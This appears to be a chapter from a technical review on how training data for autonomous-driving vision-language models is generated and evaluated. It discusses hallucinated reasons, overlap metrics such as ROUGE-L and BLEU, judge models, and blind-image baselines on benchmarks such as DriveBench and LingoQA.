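It is hard to make sure that a model ignores the future when it looks for evidence, even if it is told to. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the outcome distorts the reasons a model gives. They chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. For each scene, the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote two explanations from the same images, motion data and route text. The two prompts were identical except that one also gave the car's recorded positions over the next five seconds. Neither prompt asked the model to justify those positions.

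Two people rated every explanation without knowing which prompt had produced it. The rate of severe hallucinations, meaning invented objects, events or traffic controls that mattered to the decision, was 29% with the path hidden and 50% with it visible. In one case the model invented a mandatory-turn sign. When the raters compared the two explanations of a scene side by side, they preferred the one written without the path in 121 of 200 judgements and the one written with it in 48, with 31 ties.

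A likely reason is that the cause of a manoeuvre is often not visible in the images. A driver may turn to follow their route, or brake for something that a van hides from the cameras. A model that is given the car's path may then invent a cause, because the manoeuvre must have had one.

The 50% is not an error rate for Chain of Causation data, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose hard scenes and their prompt had neither NVIDIA's fixed list of decisions nor a way to mark a cause as unobserved. Even with the path hidden, more than a quarter of the explanations had severe hallucinations. The raters didn't see the recorded path either and judged whether a reason fitted the scene, so a good reason for stopping could get full marks even if the driver had kept going. Pairing that reason with the recorded path would create a self-contradictory training example.

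Human checkers can catch an invented sign, a reason that contradicts the car's path or a reference to something that hasn't happened yet, but they can't tell whether a visible and sensible cause was the driver's actual reason. "Slowing for the pedestrian" would pass every check at the crossroads even if the driver slowed for another reason.

Huang and colleagues propose using the recorded path only after the model has produced a decision from the scene. The model then receives several candidate paths, one of them a close match for the recorded path, and picks the one that fits its decision. Without extra training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right path in 28.1% of 500 test scenes when it received the candidates from the start, and in 56.6% when it received them after producing its decision.

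Reward-based training on 5,000 scenes raised the second figure to 77.9%. The same training raised accuracy from 39.6% to 49.5% on 500 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset not used in the training. Some of the gain, but less than half, therefore carried over to new streets and cameras.

### Questions about what the driver did not do

When the cause of a driver's action is unknown, questions can also ask about consequences. Wang, Yu and colleagues sorted the recorded paths in nuScenes into typical manoeuvres, such as stopping, accelerating, turning left or making a U-turn, and tried these out in each scene. A program uses the labels to check whether the car would hit something, leave the road or run a red light. For rules that the labels don't cover, GPT-4 judges a verbal description of the manoeuvre against the images. GPT-4 then turns the findings into questions and answers.

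At the crossroads, such a question might be "What would happen if I kept my speed and turned right?" The answer, that the car would hit the pedestrian, can be worked out from positions and speeds without knowing what the driver was thinking. However, it assumes that the pedestrian would have kept walking as the car approached.

People checked the questions for a selection of varied scenes while the team refined its rules and prompts. Large-scale generation then began, with further human quality control. The team also learned to ask GPT-4 to describe the images before giving it the labels, because GPT-4 overlooked image details when it received both together.

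To measure the benefit of the OmniDrive questions, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained one version of their model on paths alone and another on both paths and questions. Neither received the car's own speed. With the questions, the average distance from the recorded path fell from 2.43 to 2.34 metres, and the collision rate fell from 3.22% to 1.90%. Giving the second version ego-state information, which includes the car's speed, cut the distance to 0.40 metres, a far larger reduction than the questions produced.

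Oh and Lee suggest that such gains could come from models that seldom turn. When they added OmniDrive's counterfactual reasoning to training, the share of planned paths that went at least 0.3 metres to the side fell from 8.85% to 3.07%. Where the human driver had moved left, it fell from 29.52% to 11.21%. Most nuScenes paths are nearly straight, so a model that seldom turns can stay close to the recorded path on average while missing more of the turns. The drop in collisions may still be real, but results on turns should appear separately from the average.

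The pair also trained small models on accident videos with stricter counterfactuals, in which the model reasons about whether the accident would have happened without its cause. This made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model more cautious. It chose to stop or slow down in 69% of ordinary clips without an accident, compared with 25% for a version trained without the counterfactuals. But it was no better at identifying the danger. Masking the object that caused an accident changed its decision in 52.4% of cases, and masking an irrelevant object changed it in 54.6%.

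### Searching for rare scenes

None of these methods adds new events. *Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws more than 80,000 clips of four kinds of unusual, unstructured road scene from eight public datasets. It reports that models trained with these clips did better in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Searching saves annotators from watching hours of uneventful driving, but it can't find more cases than the sources contain. Rare scenes can also come with poor explanations, and some of NVIDIA's examples of faulty reasoning are from Impromptu VLA.

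The Waymo end-to-end set (WOD-E2E) also concentrates on rare situations, but its distinctive labels are human ratings of several possible paths for each scene. A planner receives the rating of the rated path closest to its own, within a tolerance that depends on speed. A planner that carefully passes a stopped van can therefore score well even if the recorded driver waited behind it.

These ratings are scarce too. The Qwen team took 557,000 planning samples from about 2,000 of the dataset's clips, but only 479 scenarios with ratings were available for its reward-based training. After that training, its model scored 8.45 on the validation scenes, above the human driver's 8.13, but it had trained on the ratings for those scenes. It scored 7.91 on the test scenes. Ratings also don't explain why a path is good, so they can correct a planner's path without teaching it to explain its choice.

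### Labelling internet video

Dashcam videos on YouTube and Bilibili offer far more variety than any test fleet. ScenePilot-4K, which is built from such videos, covers 63 countries and regions and 1,210 cities. Wang, Chu and colleagues cut the videos into five-second clips of ten frames and had programs label everything. Qwen2-VL-72B generates a short description and a risk level from the fourth frame of each clip. One program detects road users, and another reconstructs the camera's path from the images. Distances come from an assumed camera height or, if that fails, from the typical height of the objects in view. The resulting dataset has more than 400 million question-answer pairs.

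The team compared its reconstructed paths with nuScenes and its spatial labels with another dataset, and it deleted paths that looked physically implausible. It lists more human verification as future work. The labels cover what is in the scene and how risky it is, so this large dataset provides little information about why a driver acted.

The test results show how machine-made labels can distort a comparison. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 200,000 of the samples got 80.57% of the risk levels right, compared with 71.64% for GPT-5, but the answer key was Qwen2-VL-72B's own labels, each based on one frame. A model that judged risk better than Qwen2-VL-72B would lose points wherever its answers differed from those labels. The trained model may have learned about risk, or it may have learned how Qwen2-VL-72B uses the words low, medium and high, and the score doesn't show which.

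Training made a larger difference to judging distances and directions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.46 out of 100 on spatial perception after training, against 47.07 for GPT-5. It scored only 29.52% on naming the car's driving behaviour, such as braking or turning left. ReasonDrive's 7-billion-parameter model got worse at this after training, falling from 14.38% to 10.50%, although its overall planning score rose from 19.95 to 76.87 because it predicted positions much better.

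Wang, Chu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Chinese clips alone and tested it on clips from other countries. Its descriptions were still good, but it named the right behaviour in only 12 or 13% of cases, and the team concludes that planning suffers most from a change of region. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the same model's overall planning scores abroad, between 57 and 63, were higher than the 51 of the version trained and tested on a mix of regions. Also, a change in speed of only 0.15 metres per second per second counts as accelerating or braking, so a small error in a path reconstructed from video could change the behaviour label.

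### Rewriting old data, and what models learn from it

The Qwen team rewrote and filtered public datasets, and made most multiple-choice questions open-ended. These changes give a model consistent material to learn from but add no new reasoning.

The team therefore generated its own reasoning data, following NVIDIA's example. A program reduces the recorded path to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down and turning right. Qwen3.7-Plus then writes a reason for the manoeuvre, using the images, past motion and route. Judge models answer fixed questions about whether the reason matches the path, what part each cited object plays and whether the text reveals future events. Of the 2.83 million planning samples, 685,000 have a reason that passed these checks. The labelling model is still given the outcome, though in a coarser form than in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and judge models from the same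 family may miss the same things it does.

Two of the team's tests help to separate content from format. In the first, built from PhysicalAI-AV, an answer counts only if it correctly identifies both the key objects and the decision. The general model the team started from scored 2.58%, and the finished model scored 41.26%. No other model in the comparison scored above 5.73%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 3.44% despite its 3 million reasoning traces, and the team suggests that unfamiliar instructions and input formats may explain this. If a model with that training can score 3%, much of the jump to 41% probably reflects familiarity with the expected kind of answer.

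The second test, annotated by experts, covers driving decisions in Chinese cities. The training data contained nothing comparable, so the rise in score from 59% to 71% is a better estimate of what the model learned about driving. However, the test is in-house, so outsiders can't check it.

Copying a larger model's answers can also weaken a model's general vision skills. When Huang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model to imitate Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it picked the right path 84.1% of the time, more often than after reward-based training. But its average on general vision tests fell from 54.81% to 51.80%, whereas reward-based training raised it to 56.09%. The imitating model also scored much higher for the faithfulness of its reasoning (0.934 against 0.658). Some of that lead may reflect style, because the grader was the model it had learned to imitate, though the grader's marks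 agreed well with human ones.

When the Qwen team added written reasons to its planner's input, the planner's rating on the Waymo test scenes rose only from 7.76 to 7.78 before reward-based training. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test of two driving models, including Alpamayo-1.5, in which researchers replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned path hardly changed as long as the model had the images or the car's past motion. Training on reasons could still improve a planner indirectly, by shaping what the model attends to, but a better path does not prove that the model followed its stated reason.

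### Simulation

A simulator can record the cause of a car's action, as in the CARLA part of DriveLM, along with traffic-light states and hidden pedestrians. Simulated drives are therefore well suited to measuring how often a labelling model's reasons are true. A dataset builder could show the model the images and the car's path, ask why the car braked, and compare the answer with the recorded cause.

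A simulator can also produce rare events on demand. To get 100 cases of a child running out from behind a van, a builder runs the scene 100 times instead of driving 5 million km. But runs of the same script are not independent events, even if the van and weather change each time. A model can learn the script, for example that a van parked alone on an empty street always hides a child. Builders can also stage only the events they think of, so the few recorded cases remain the only source of events nobody thought of.

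## Scoring the answers

For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the model's letter with the correct one. For free-text answers, testers either count the words an answer shares with a reference answer or have a second language model, called a judge model, grade it. These methods can rank the same models differently, so a score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

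### Exact match

Exact match counts an answer only if it names the correct option, so a model that replies in an unexpected form gets no credit. In its comparison, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gave zero to replies that the scoring program could not read. Alpamayo-1.5 answered a question about the car's lane with an object tag in DriveLM's style, which was not among the options. It scored 9.13% on VLADBench, a multiple-choice driving benchmark, below what random guessing would normally get.

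Exact match also gives full marks for a right answer chosen for the wrong reason. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other unusual events. GPT-5 scored 97.83% when asked whether a clip showed anything unusual or dangerous, but only 46.52% when a judge model compared its explanation with the reference. Every clip contains such an event, so a program that always answers "true" would score 100% on the first task. The explanation score is much better evidence of understanding, though it is strict, because an explanation has to match the reference on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing.

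### Counting shared words

The older measures for free text come from research on translation and summarisation. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If the series has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, then $L/m$ is the precision (how much of the answer matches) and $L/n$ is the recall (how much of the reference the answer covers). A common version of the score gives both equal weight:

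$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

BLEU measures only precision. It calculates it for single words and runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results and penalises answers shorter than the reference. CIDEr also compares runs of words, but gives less weight to those that are common throughout the dataset, so "braking" counts for more than "the".

Suppose the reference answer is "The car ahead is braking, so slow down", which has eight words. The answer "The car ahead is braking, so speed up" could cause a crash, but six of its eight words match in order, so it scores $2 \times 6 / (8+8) = 0.75$. The answer "Ease off, because the vehicle in front has its brake lights on" gives the right advice in twelve words, but only "the" matches, so it scores $2 \times 1 / (12+8) = 0.10$.

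| Answer | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead is braking, so speed up | 0.75 | 0.68 | Wrong |
| The car ahead is not braking, so do not slow down | 0.84 | 0.32 | Wrong |
| Ease off, because the vehicle in front has its brake lights on | 0.10 | 0 | Right |

The second answer contradicts the reference but gets the highest ROUGE-L score because it contains every word of the reference in order. BLEU penalises it more because the added words break up the longer runs of matching words, but both measures give the only correct answer the lowest score.

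Real answers produce similar results. In one LingoQA example from Marcu and colleagues, the reference answer was that the traffic lights were green, and the model's answer was that they were red. This wrong answer had a CIDEr score of 329, not far below the 362 that a group of people averaged on the whole test. In another, the reference answer was "None", and the model's correct answer, that there were no cars driving in its direction, scored 0.11.

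These errors do not cancel out over a whole test. People who saw a single frame of each LingoQA clip scored 10.64 on BLEU, while Marcu and colleagues' model scored 15.00 with five frames. The model also scored slightly higher on CIDEr and on METEOR, another overlap measure. But on the team's classifier, Lingo-Judge, the people scored 81.8% and the model 60.8%.

Testers can score answers without relying on shared words by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares the answers of people and models to questions about driving in Lima and New York, points out that low similarity doesn't show whether two answers contradict each other or are about different things. The benchmark therefore uses a judge model to check first whether two answers are comparable and only then whether they agree.

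### When a model learns the answer template

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* objects that such scores reward fit to the training data. For example, one DriveLM reference consists of six words of advice, to turn left and slow gradually, followed by the stock phrase "are safe actions to take for the ego vehicle in this scenario". If a model gave nearly the opposite advice, "Turn right, accelerate", followed by the same phrase, 13 of its 15 words would match the reference in order, and it would score 0.79 on ROUGE-L.

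Xie and colleagues found signs of this effect when they built DriveBench. They compared a model trained on DriveLM with general models, scoring the same answers with both ROUGE-L and a judge model. On questions about what other road users would do, the DriveLM model was clearly ahead on ROUGE-L. The judge model gave it 44.33 out of 100, below GPT-4o at 51.30 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL at 49.35. The team concluded that training on the small DriveLM dataset had mostly taught the model the answer template.

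Results on the planning questions are more mixed. According to the appendix to the first version of Xie and colleagues' paper, the DriveLM model scored 53.12 on ROUGE-L, compared with 12.26 for Qwen2-VL and 6.54 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o tended to write long lists of advice, which lower precision. GPT-4o had the highest judge score, 75.75, but the DriveLM model came second with 68.71, ahead of Qwen2-VL's 61.30. Training may therefore have taught the DriveLM model something about planning too, or the judge may also have favoured answers phrased like the reference. The DriveLM model still scored 46.83 on ROUGE-L when it received black images, which fits the template explanation.

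In LingoQA, people rated GPT-4V and Marcu and colleagues' trained model almost equally, at 56.6% and 57.1%, but the trained model's BLEU score was more than twice as high. A higher overlap score after training on a benchmark's own data is therefore weak evidence that a model understands road scenes better.

### What the judge is told

A judge model can recognise that "ease off" and "slow down" mean the same thing, but its scores depend heavily on its instructions. In the simplest prompt, testers supply the reference answer and the tested model's answer and request a score from 0 to 100. They can add a rubric that divides the points among criteria such as the correct action, the reasoning and clarity. They can also include the question and a description of the objects in the scene.

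Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade the same answer three times, with more information each time. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed because there was no safety issue, while the graded answer was to slow down or stop for a truck described as partly blocking the road. GPT-3.5 gave it 86 points when provided with only the rubric, the reference and the answer. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and also adding a description of the object lowered it to 60.

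The score of 86 included 35 of the 40 points for predicting the right action, although the two actions conflict. If the reference is right, even the final score of 60 is too high. If a truck was blocking the road, the reference was wrong and the model deserved full marks, but a judge given only text cannot check whether the truck was there. Scores varied more between answers when the judge had more information, which the team considered an improvement. Greater variation makes it easier to tell models apart, but checking whether the scores are accurate requires comparing them with human scores.

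A rubric can also fail to fit the question. One of the team's rubrics reserved 20 points for predicting motion, and the judge applied it to a question that asked only which objects were important. In the printed examples, every model got none of those points. In a scene with lost camera frames, LLaVA-NeXT named objects that were not visible and still got 58 points, while GPT-4o, which named visible objects, got 60.

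GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and current judges should make fewer of these mistakes. But even a better judge would still have to follow an unsuitable rubric, and it could not spot an invented object without information about the scene. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) therefore gives its judge the relevant camera image as well as the text. The judge must be strict on facts, lenient on wording, and reject any answer that matches the reference but clearly lacks support in the image. This could catch some bad labels, but the judge is itself a vision-language model and can misread the image.

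### How people scored 93.3% and 47.67

DriveBench reports that people got 93.3% of the multiple-choice perception questions right but scored only 47.67 out of 100 on the judge's scale. Almost all of the difference comes from the rubric, which gave 50 points for the correct option and up to 50 more for an explanation, based on criteria such as describing the object and considering the weather. The participants only clicked on an option, so they could get at most 50 points per question.

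Xie and colleagues tested people on 15 frames, and 93.3% corresponds to 14 right answers out of 15. The rubric should have given them an average of

$$\frac{14 \times 50}{15} = 46.67$$

points. The judge gave one point more on average, so it did not follow the rubric exactly.

The models had to explain their choices, and the explanations could earn points even when the choice was wrong. InternVL2, with 8 billion parameters, picked the right option 56.5% of the time and scored 46.60 points, almost as many as the people. With black images, it was right only 23.5% of the time, but its score rose to 52.46. The main results table also makes it harder to compare models with people, because it averages the models' scores on multiple-choice and open questions, while people answered only the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o's score in that table is 35.37, but it scored 41.87 on the questions that people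 also answered.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scale may be unfair to people and also report accuracy. Accuracy should be the main result for multiple-choice questions. Testers who also grade explanations should report those marks separately, since 50 points can mean a right answer with no explanation or a half-right answer with a mediocre explanation.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

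Lingo-Judge learned to grade from human verdicts instead of written instructions. Marcu and colleagues had annotators mark answers from early versions of their models as right or wrong. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa-V3, a compact language model, to predict these verdicts from the question, a reference answer and the answer being graded. In further rounds, people corrected the classifier's mistakes and added the corrections to its training data.

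The classifier gives the probability that an answer is correct. It never sees the video. It compares the model's answer $a$ with both of the question's reference answers, $r_0$ and $r_1$, and keeps the higher of the two probabilities $F$:

$$S = \max_{j \in \{0,1\}} F(a, r_j)$$

Lingo-Judge agreed with human verdicts on 95% of a held-out set. GPT-4 agreed on 90.6%, or 91.2% when it first worked out a grading strategy. Lingo-Judge graded the whole test in about 10 seconds, while GPT-4 took between 13 and 50 minutes.

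The team also compared average scores for 17 systems with human ratings. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two methods rank the systems, was 0.950 for Lingo-Judge and 0.835 for BLEU. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.993 for Lingo-Judge and 0.881 for BLEU. Two of the 17 systems were groups of people, who scored far above every model, and such outliers can raise a Pearson correlation. Without them, the Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.97 for Lingo-Judge and 0.78 for BLEU, a wider gap than before.

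Lingo-Judge's scores can differ from human scores when answers are unlike those it was trained on. FUYU, a model whose answers were long and mostly wrong, scored 17.69% with human graders but 45.4% with Lingo-Judge. GPT-4V's answers in a style labelled "incorrect" also scored 17.69% with human graders, but 26.2% with Lingo-Judge. The classifier was trained on short answers like the annotators', and its training questions and reference answers came from the LingoQA test set. Marcu and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to work well on new questions.

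*Qwen-Drive-1.0* called Lingo-Judge lenient and inconsistent and used the general model Qwen-Plus instead. Its driving model scored 79.4 with Lingo-Judge and 77.8 with Qwen-Plus, a difference of eight questions out of 500. The FUYU result suggests that the difference could be much larger for a model that writes long answers. LingoQA scores graded by Qwen-Plus are not comparable with older scores from Lingo-Judge.

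### The case for judges and the case against

The main argument for judge models is that drivers don't choose their reasons from a list of four options. Manalu and colleagues wanted to test whether a model would notice and explain a hazard without such a list. Literal text matching can't score these explanations, and people can't grade thousands of them every time a developer changes a model. The team's judge model only has to output yes or no, depending on whether an answer describes the same event as the reference.

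The team checked three possible judges against people on samples of 100 answers, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when most answers are wrong. If people accept only 9 of 100 answers, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 91% of the time, but its kappa is zero. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.96 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.85. A combination of several models reached only 0.54, so adding judges does not necessarily help.

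Huang and colleagues checked their judge on 200 longer driving explanations. The judge agreed with a human annotator in 92% of cases on whether the predicted direction and speed matched the recorded path. For the graded score, which is less clear-cut, the Spearman correlation was 0.78.

However, this agreement holds only for a particular judge model, prompt and kind of answer. A developer can replace or withdraw a commercial judge, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. Judges can also give credit for an answer that gets the most important detail wrong. In an example from Marcu and colleagues, GPT-4 praised a model for accurately naming the colour of a traffic light, although the model had named the wrong colour. The prompt had told GPT-4 to be compassionate and to reward partly correct answers. Under such instructions, an answer that correctly says the car ahead is braking but recommends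 speeding up could earn partial credit.

Judges may also prefer certain models. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) had three researchers grade answers without knowing which model wrote them or what grades the judge had given. It found the judge a reliable substitute for experts but did not rule out such preferences. Manalu and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the models under test, while the Qwen team used a Qwen model to grade its own models.

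These objections are reasons to use the judge carefully, not to drop it, because the alternatives for scoring free text are worse. Testers can keep to one version of the judge, publish the prompt and have people grade a sample of answers from every model, including those with unusual styles. A yes-or-no verdict is also easier to check than a mark out of 100. However, a reliable judge cannot make up for a badly chosen question. GPT-5's score on DashBench ranged from 19.95% to 46.52% depending on how the team worded its request.

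### Errors that differ in danger

General scoring methods such as exact match, ROUGE-L and a yes-or-no judge don't account for how dangerous an error is. A model that calls a red light green might send the car into crossing traffic, but these methods score that mistake the same as calling a green light red, which might make the car stop for no reason.

A rubric with a safety criterion does not necessarily solve this. Xie and colleagues describe two scenes in which the reference answer was to turn left. In the first, GPT-4o advised preparing to steer right, which could have caused a collision with a white car. In the second, it advised slowing down on an empty road, which was harmless. The judge's rubric had a safety criterion, but the judge gave the dangerous answer 86 points and the harmless one 75.

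An average can also hide low marks on a few safety criteria. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses the scoring method of the DriveLMM-o1 benchmark, in which a judge gives marks from 1 to 10 on twelve criteria. Two of them are risk assessment and obeying traffic rules, and others include repetition and missing details. If all twelve count equally, a model with the lowest mark on risk assessment and traffic rules and full marks on the rest still averages 8.5.

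One remedy is to weight each error by its likely harm. Suppose model A makes ten harmless errors on 100 questions and model B makes five dangerous ones. B has the higher accuracy, 95% to 90%, but A scores better if a dangerous error counts more than twice as much as a harmless one. The weights are hard to choose because the harm depends on speed, distance and what the car does with the answer. Heavy penalties for missed hazards would also favour a model that reports too many hazards, which is a problem because braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is also dangerous.

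*WaymoQA* (2025) reports scores on safety-critical questions separately instead of using weights. On its video questions, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% overall, 79.1% on normal scenes and 61.6% on safety-critical ones. Human experts scored about 96% on both. The separate scores show a weakness that isn't visible in the overall score, but they don't distinguish between types of error. If the question is whether it is safe to pull out, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" still count the same. Testers could also report missed hazards and false alarms separately, which requires no weights and would show when a model is too cautious.

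The judge needs a similar check. *DriveJudge* (2026), which evaluates driving behaviour rather than answers, uses human labels on 1,083 samples to test separately how well a metric detects bad driving. An answer judge that agrees with people 95% of the time would still misgrade about 25 of LingoQA's 500 questions, and the agreement rate does not show whether those are minor mistakes about parked cars or answers that would send the car through a red light.

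## Checking that the answers come from the images

In DriveLM's validation data, 628 of the 799 questions about the ego vehicle's next movement have "going straight" as the steering answer. A program that always gives this answer gets the steering right 78.6% of the time without using any images. To know whether a model uses the images, a tester therefore has to find out how much of its score it could get without them, and four checks can help.

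| Check | What the tester does | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | Gives every question the most common answer | A model that scores about the same may have learned only which answer is common |
| Blind baseline | Asks the same questions without the images | If the score holds up, the images added little to it. If it falls below chance, the model is probably declining to answer |
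| Degraded images | Adds fog, blur or other damage, and has people answer too | A small drop is a good sign only if the damage hides something and the blind score is low |
| Swapped images | Shows a different scene in which the right answer is different | If the model's answer stays the same, the image did not decide it |

### Lopsided answers

One remedy for lopsided answers is to calculate the accuracy for each kind of answer separately and then take the average. With $K$ kinds of answer, this balanced accuracy is

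$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct answers of kind } k}{\text{questions of kind } k}$$

If a tester sorts DriveLM's steering answers into left, straight and right, a model that always answers "straight" gets 100% on that category and 0% on the other two, so its balanced accuracy (the average across categories) is one third. DriveLM itself uses five categories because it separates slight turns from full ones, and across those the same model's balanced accuracy is 20%.

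Balanced accuracy can rank two systems in the opposite order from overall accuracy. A model that recognises 80% of the cases of going straight and 60% of the turns would have an overall accuracy of 75.7%, below the 78.6% of the program that ignores the images. Its balanced accuracy would be 66.7%, twice the program's.

The 78.6% applies only to steering. A full answer also gives one of five speeds, and the most common combination, going straight and driving fast, accounts for 189 of the 799 answers (23.7%), so a model can't get a high score on the full questions by always giving the same answer. When Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM's own model on them, it scored 58.8% with the images and 35.9% with all the visual features set to zero, which left the language model with no information from the cameras.

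Xie and colleagues note that "going ahead" can be the right answer to more than 90% of questions about how other road users are moving. DriveLM's model scored 95.6% on these questions with the images and 90.7% with the visual features set to zero. BDD-X is also unbalanced, since most of its descriptions are of a car stopping or driving forward.

The team spread the answers in its own benchmark, DriveBench, more evenly but kept the common ones most frequent, because they are also common on real roads. "Going ahead" is still the answer to half of the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, which ask how a given object is moving. The majority baseline, which always picks this answer, scores 50%, while random guessing among the three options would score 33%. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, always answered "going ahead", so they scored exactly 50.0% with clean images, with every kind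 of damaged image and with no image at all. That score would suggest some skill if it were compared only with random guessing.

### What happened when the images went black

DriveBench, which Xie and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in October 2025, covers 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damage and completely black images. It uses 200 keyframes from DriveLM's training set, each with six camera views in 16 versions, for a total of 19,200 images. The main results use a core set of 1,261 of the 20,498 questions. The other 19,237 mention the damage or ask about it.

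The 12 models were GPT-4o, nine general open models with 4.2 to 72 billion parameters, and two driving models. People answered the multiple-choice questions for 15 of the keyframes. The table gives accuracy on the perception questions, in percent, from the first version of Xie and colleagues' paper.

| | Clean images | Black images | Snow | Lost frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | – | 80.0 | 40.0 |
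| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 51.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 56.5 | 23.5 | 62.0 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 55.0 | 34.5 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 23.5 |
| Oryx, 7B | 51.0 | 19.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 |
| DriveLM's model | 40.0 | 23.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 |
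| Dolphins | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o got 118 of the 200 questions right with the images and 119 without them. The team concluded that models often give plausible answers from general knowledge or from clues in the question. This conclusion fits about half of the models, but six others lost between 17 and 37 points when the images were blacked out. The main table of the conference paper includes only three of those six.

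Five of the six models scored well below the 33% expected from random guessing. A model that always picked an option would be unlikely to score so low by chance, so these models were probably saying that they couldn't tell, or replying in a form that matched no option. Saying that it can't tell is the right response for a model shown a black image. But a low blind score therefore doesn't prove that the questions are hard to guess. Qwen2-VL-72B could have got 50% by answering "going ahead" every time. To measure how guessable the questions are, a tester should instruct the model to choose an option even when it is unsure.

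Similar scores can also come from different sets of correct answers. GPT-4o might have got 118 questions right with the images and a partly different 119 without them, in which case the images changed many answers without improving the score. Testers should therefore count how many answers change when the images are removed.

The behaviour questions are less informative. Random guessing among their four options gets about 25%, and GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the images, so removing them could hardly lower its score. Without them it scored 24.0%, while Qwen2-VL-72B rose from 23.0% to 36.5%. One likely reason for the poor scores is that the questions ask about the car's speed, which a single frame rarely shows. People did much better, though their exact score is uncertain. The main table gives 69.5% and the first version's appendix gives 66.7%, but only 66.7% is possible with 15 questions.

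On free-text questions about what other road users will do, GPT-4o's score from the judge model fell only from 51.30 to 49.05 without the images, while Qwen2-VL-72B's fell from 49.35 to 5.57. Both models kept most of their scores on planning questions, where GPT-4o's fell from 75.75 to 73.21 and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 61.30 to 53.35. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits most scenes and often scored well, so these planning scores are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results.

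### Clues in the question

A model without images can still use clues in the question, because DriveLM's questions identify an object by camera and position. A typical one asks for the moving status of the object at (480, 520). In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model with no image infers that this point is near the centre of the picture, so the object is probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead. The camera's name also helps, since an object low in the middle of the front view is likely to be in the ego vehicle's lane, while one at the edge of a side view may be on a crossing road.

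To measure how much the coordinates help, the team replaced them with a red box drawn on the image and retested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Replacing the image with a black one also removes the box, so the model has no information about where the object is.

| How the question identifies the object | Clean images | Black images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 59.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 points |
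| Red box | 56.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 points |

Without images or coordinates, the model always guessed "going ahead" and got exactly half of the questions right. With coordinates but still no images, it got 13 more questions right, a gain of 6.5 points. The coordinates also made the images look less useful than they were.

In another test, Xie and colleagues kept the coordinates but added earlier frames. The model then scored 61.0% with clean images and 51.5% with black ones. They stress that the score with black images is still high, but the difference grew from 2.5 to 9.5 points, which suggests that part of the original problem was asking about movement with a single image.

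Builders can avoid most of this leak by marking the object on the image. If they need coordinates, they can choose the questions so that cars at similar positions turn about as often as they go straight.

### Correcting the score for guessing

A blind score can serve as the zero point of a new scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{blind score}}{100 - \text{blind score}}$$

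The result is 0 if the images add nothing and 1 (100%) if every answer is right. It is negative if the model does worse with the images. For GPT-4o on the perception questions, it is

$$\frac{59.0 - 59.5}{100 - 59.5} = \frac{-0.5}{40.5} \approx -1.2\%.$$

Nobody asked people to answer without the images, so they have no blind score of their own. GPT-4o's can stand in as an estimate of what guessing can achieve:

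$$\frac{93.3 - 59.5}{100 - 59.5} = \frac{33.8}{40.5} \approx 83.5\%.$$

GPT-4o scores 34 points below people before the correction and 85 points below after it. But the corrected human score is imprecise. People got 14 of 15 questions right, so their true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 99%, or about 26% to 97% after correction.

The corrected score depends heavily on the choice of zero point. If the zero point is a model's own blind score, a model that declines to answer without images gets a higher corrected score. Qwen2-VL-72B, with a blind score of 23.5%, gets a corrected score of 48%, although it answered only two more questions correctly than GPT-4o did. Using the majority baseline of 50% as the zero point avoids this problem and gives Qwen2-VL-72B 20%, GPT-4o 18% and people 87%.

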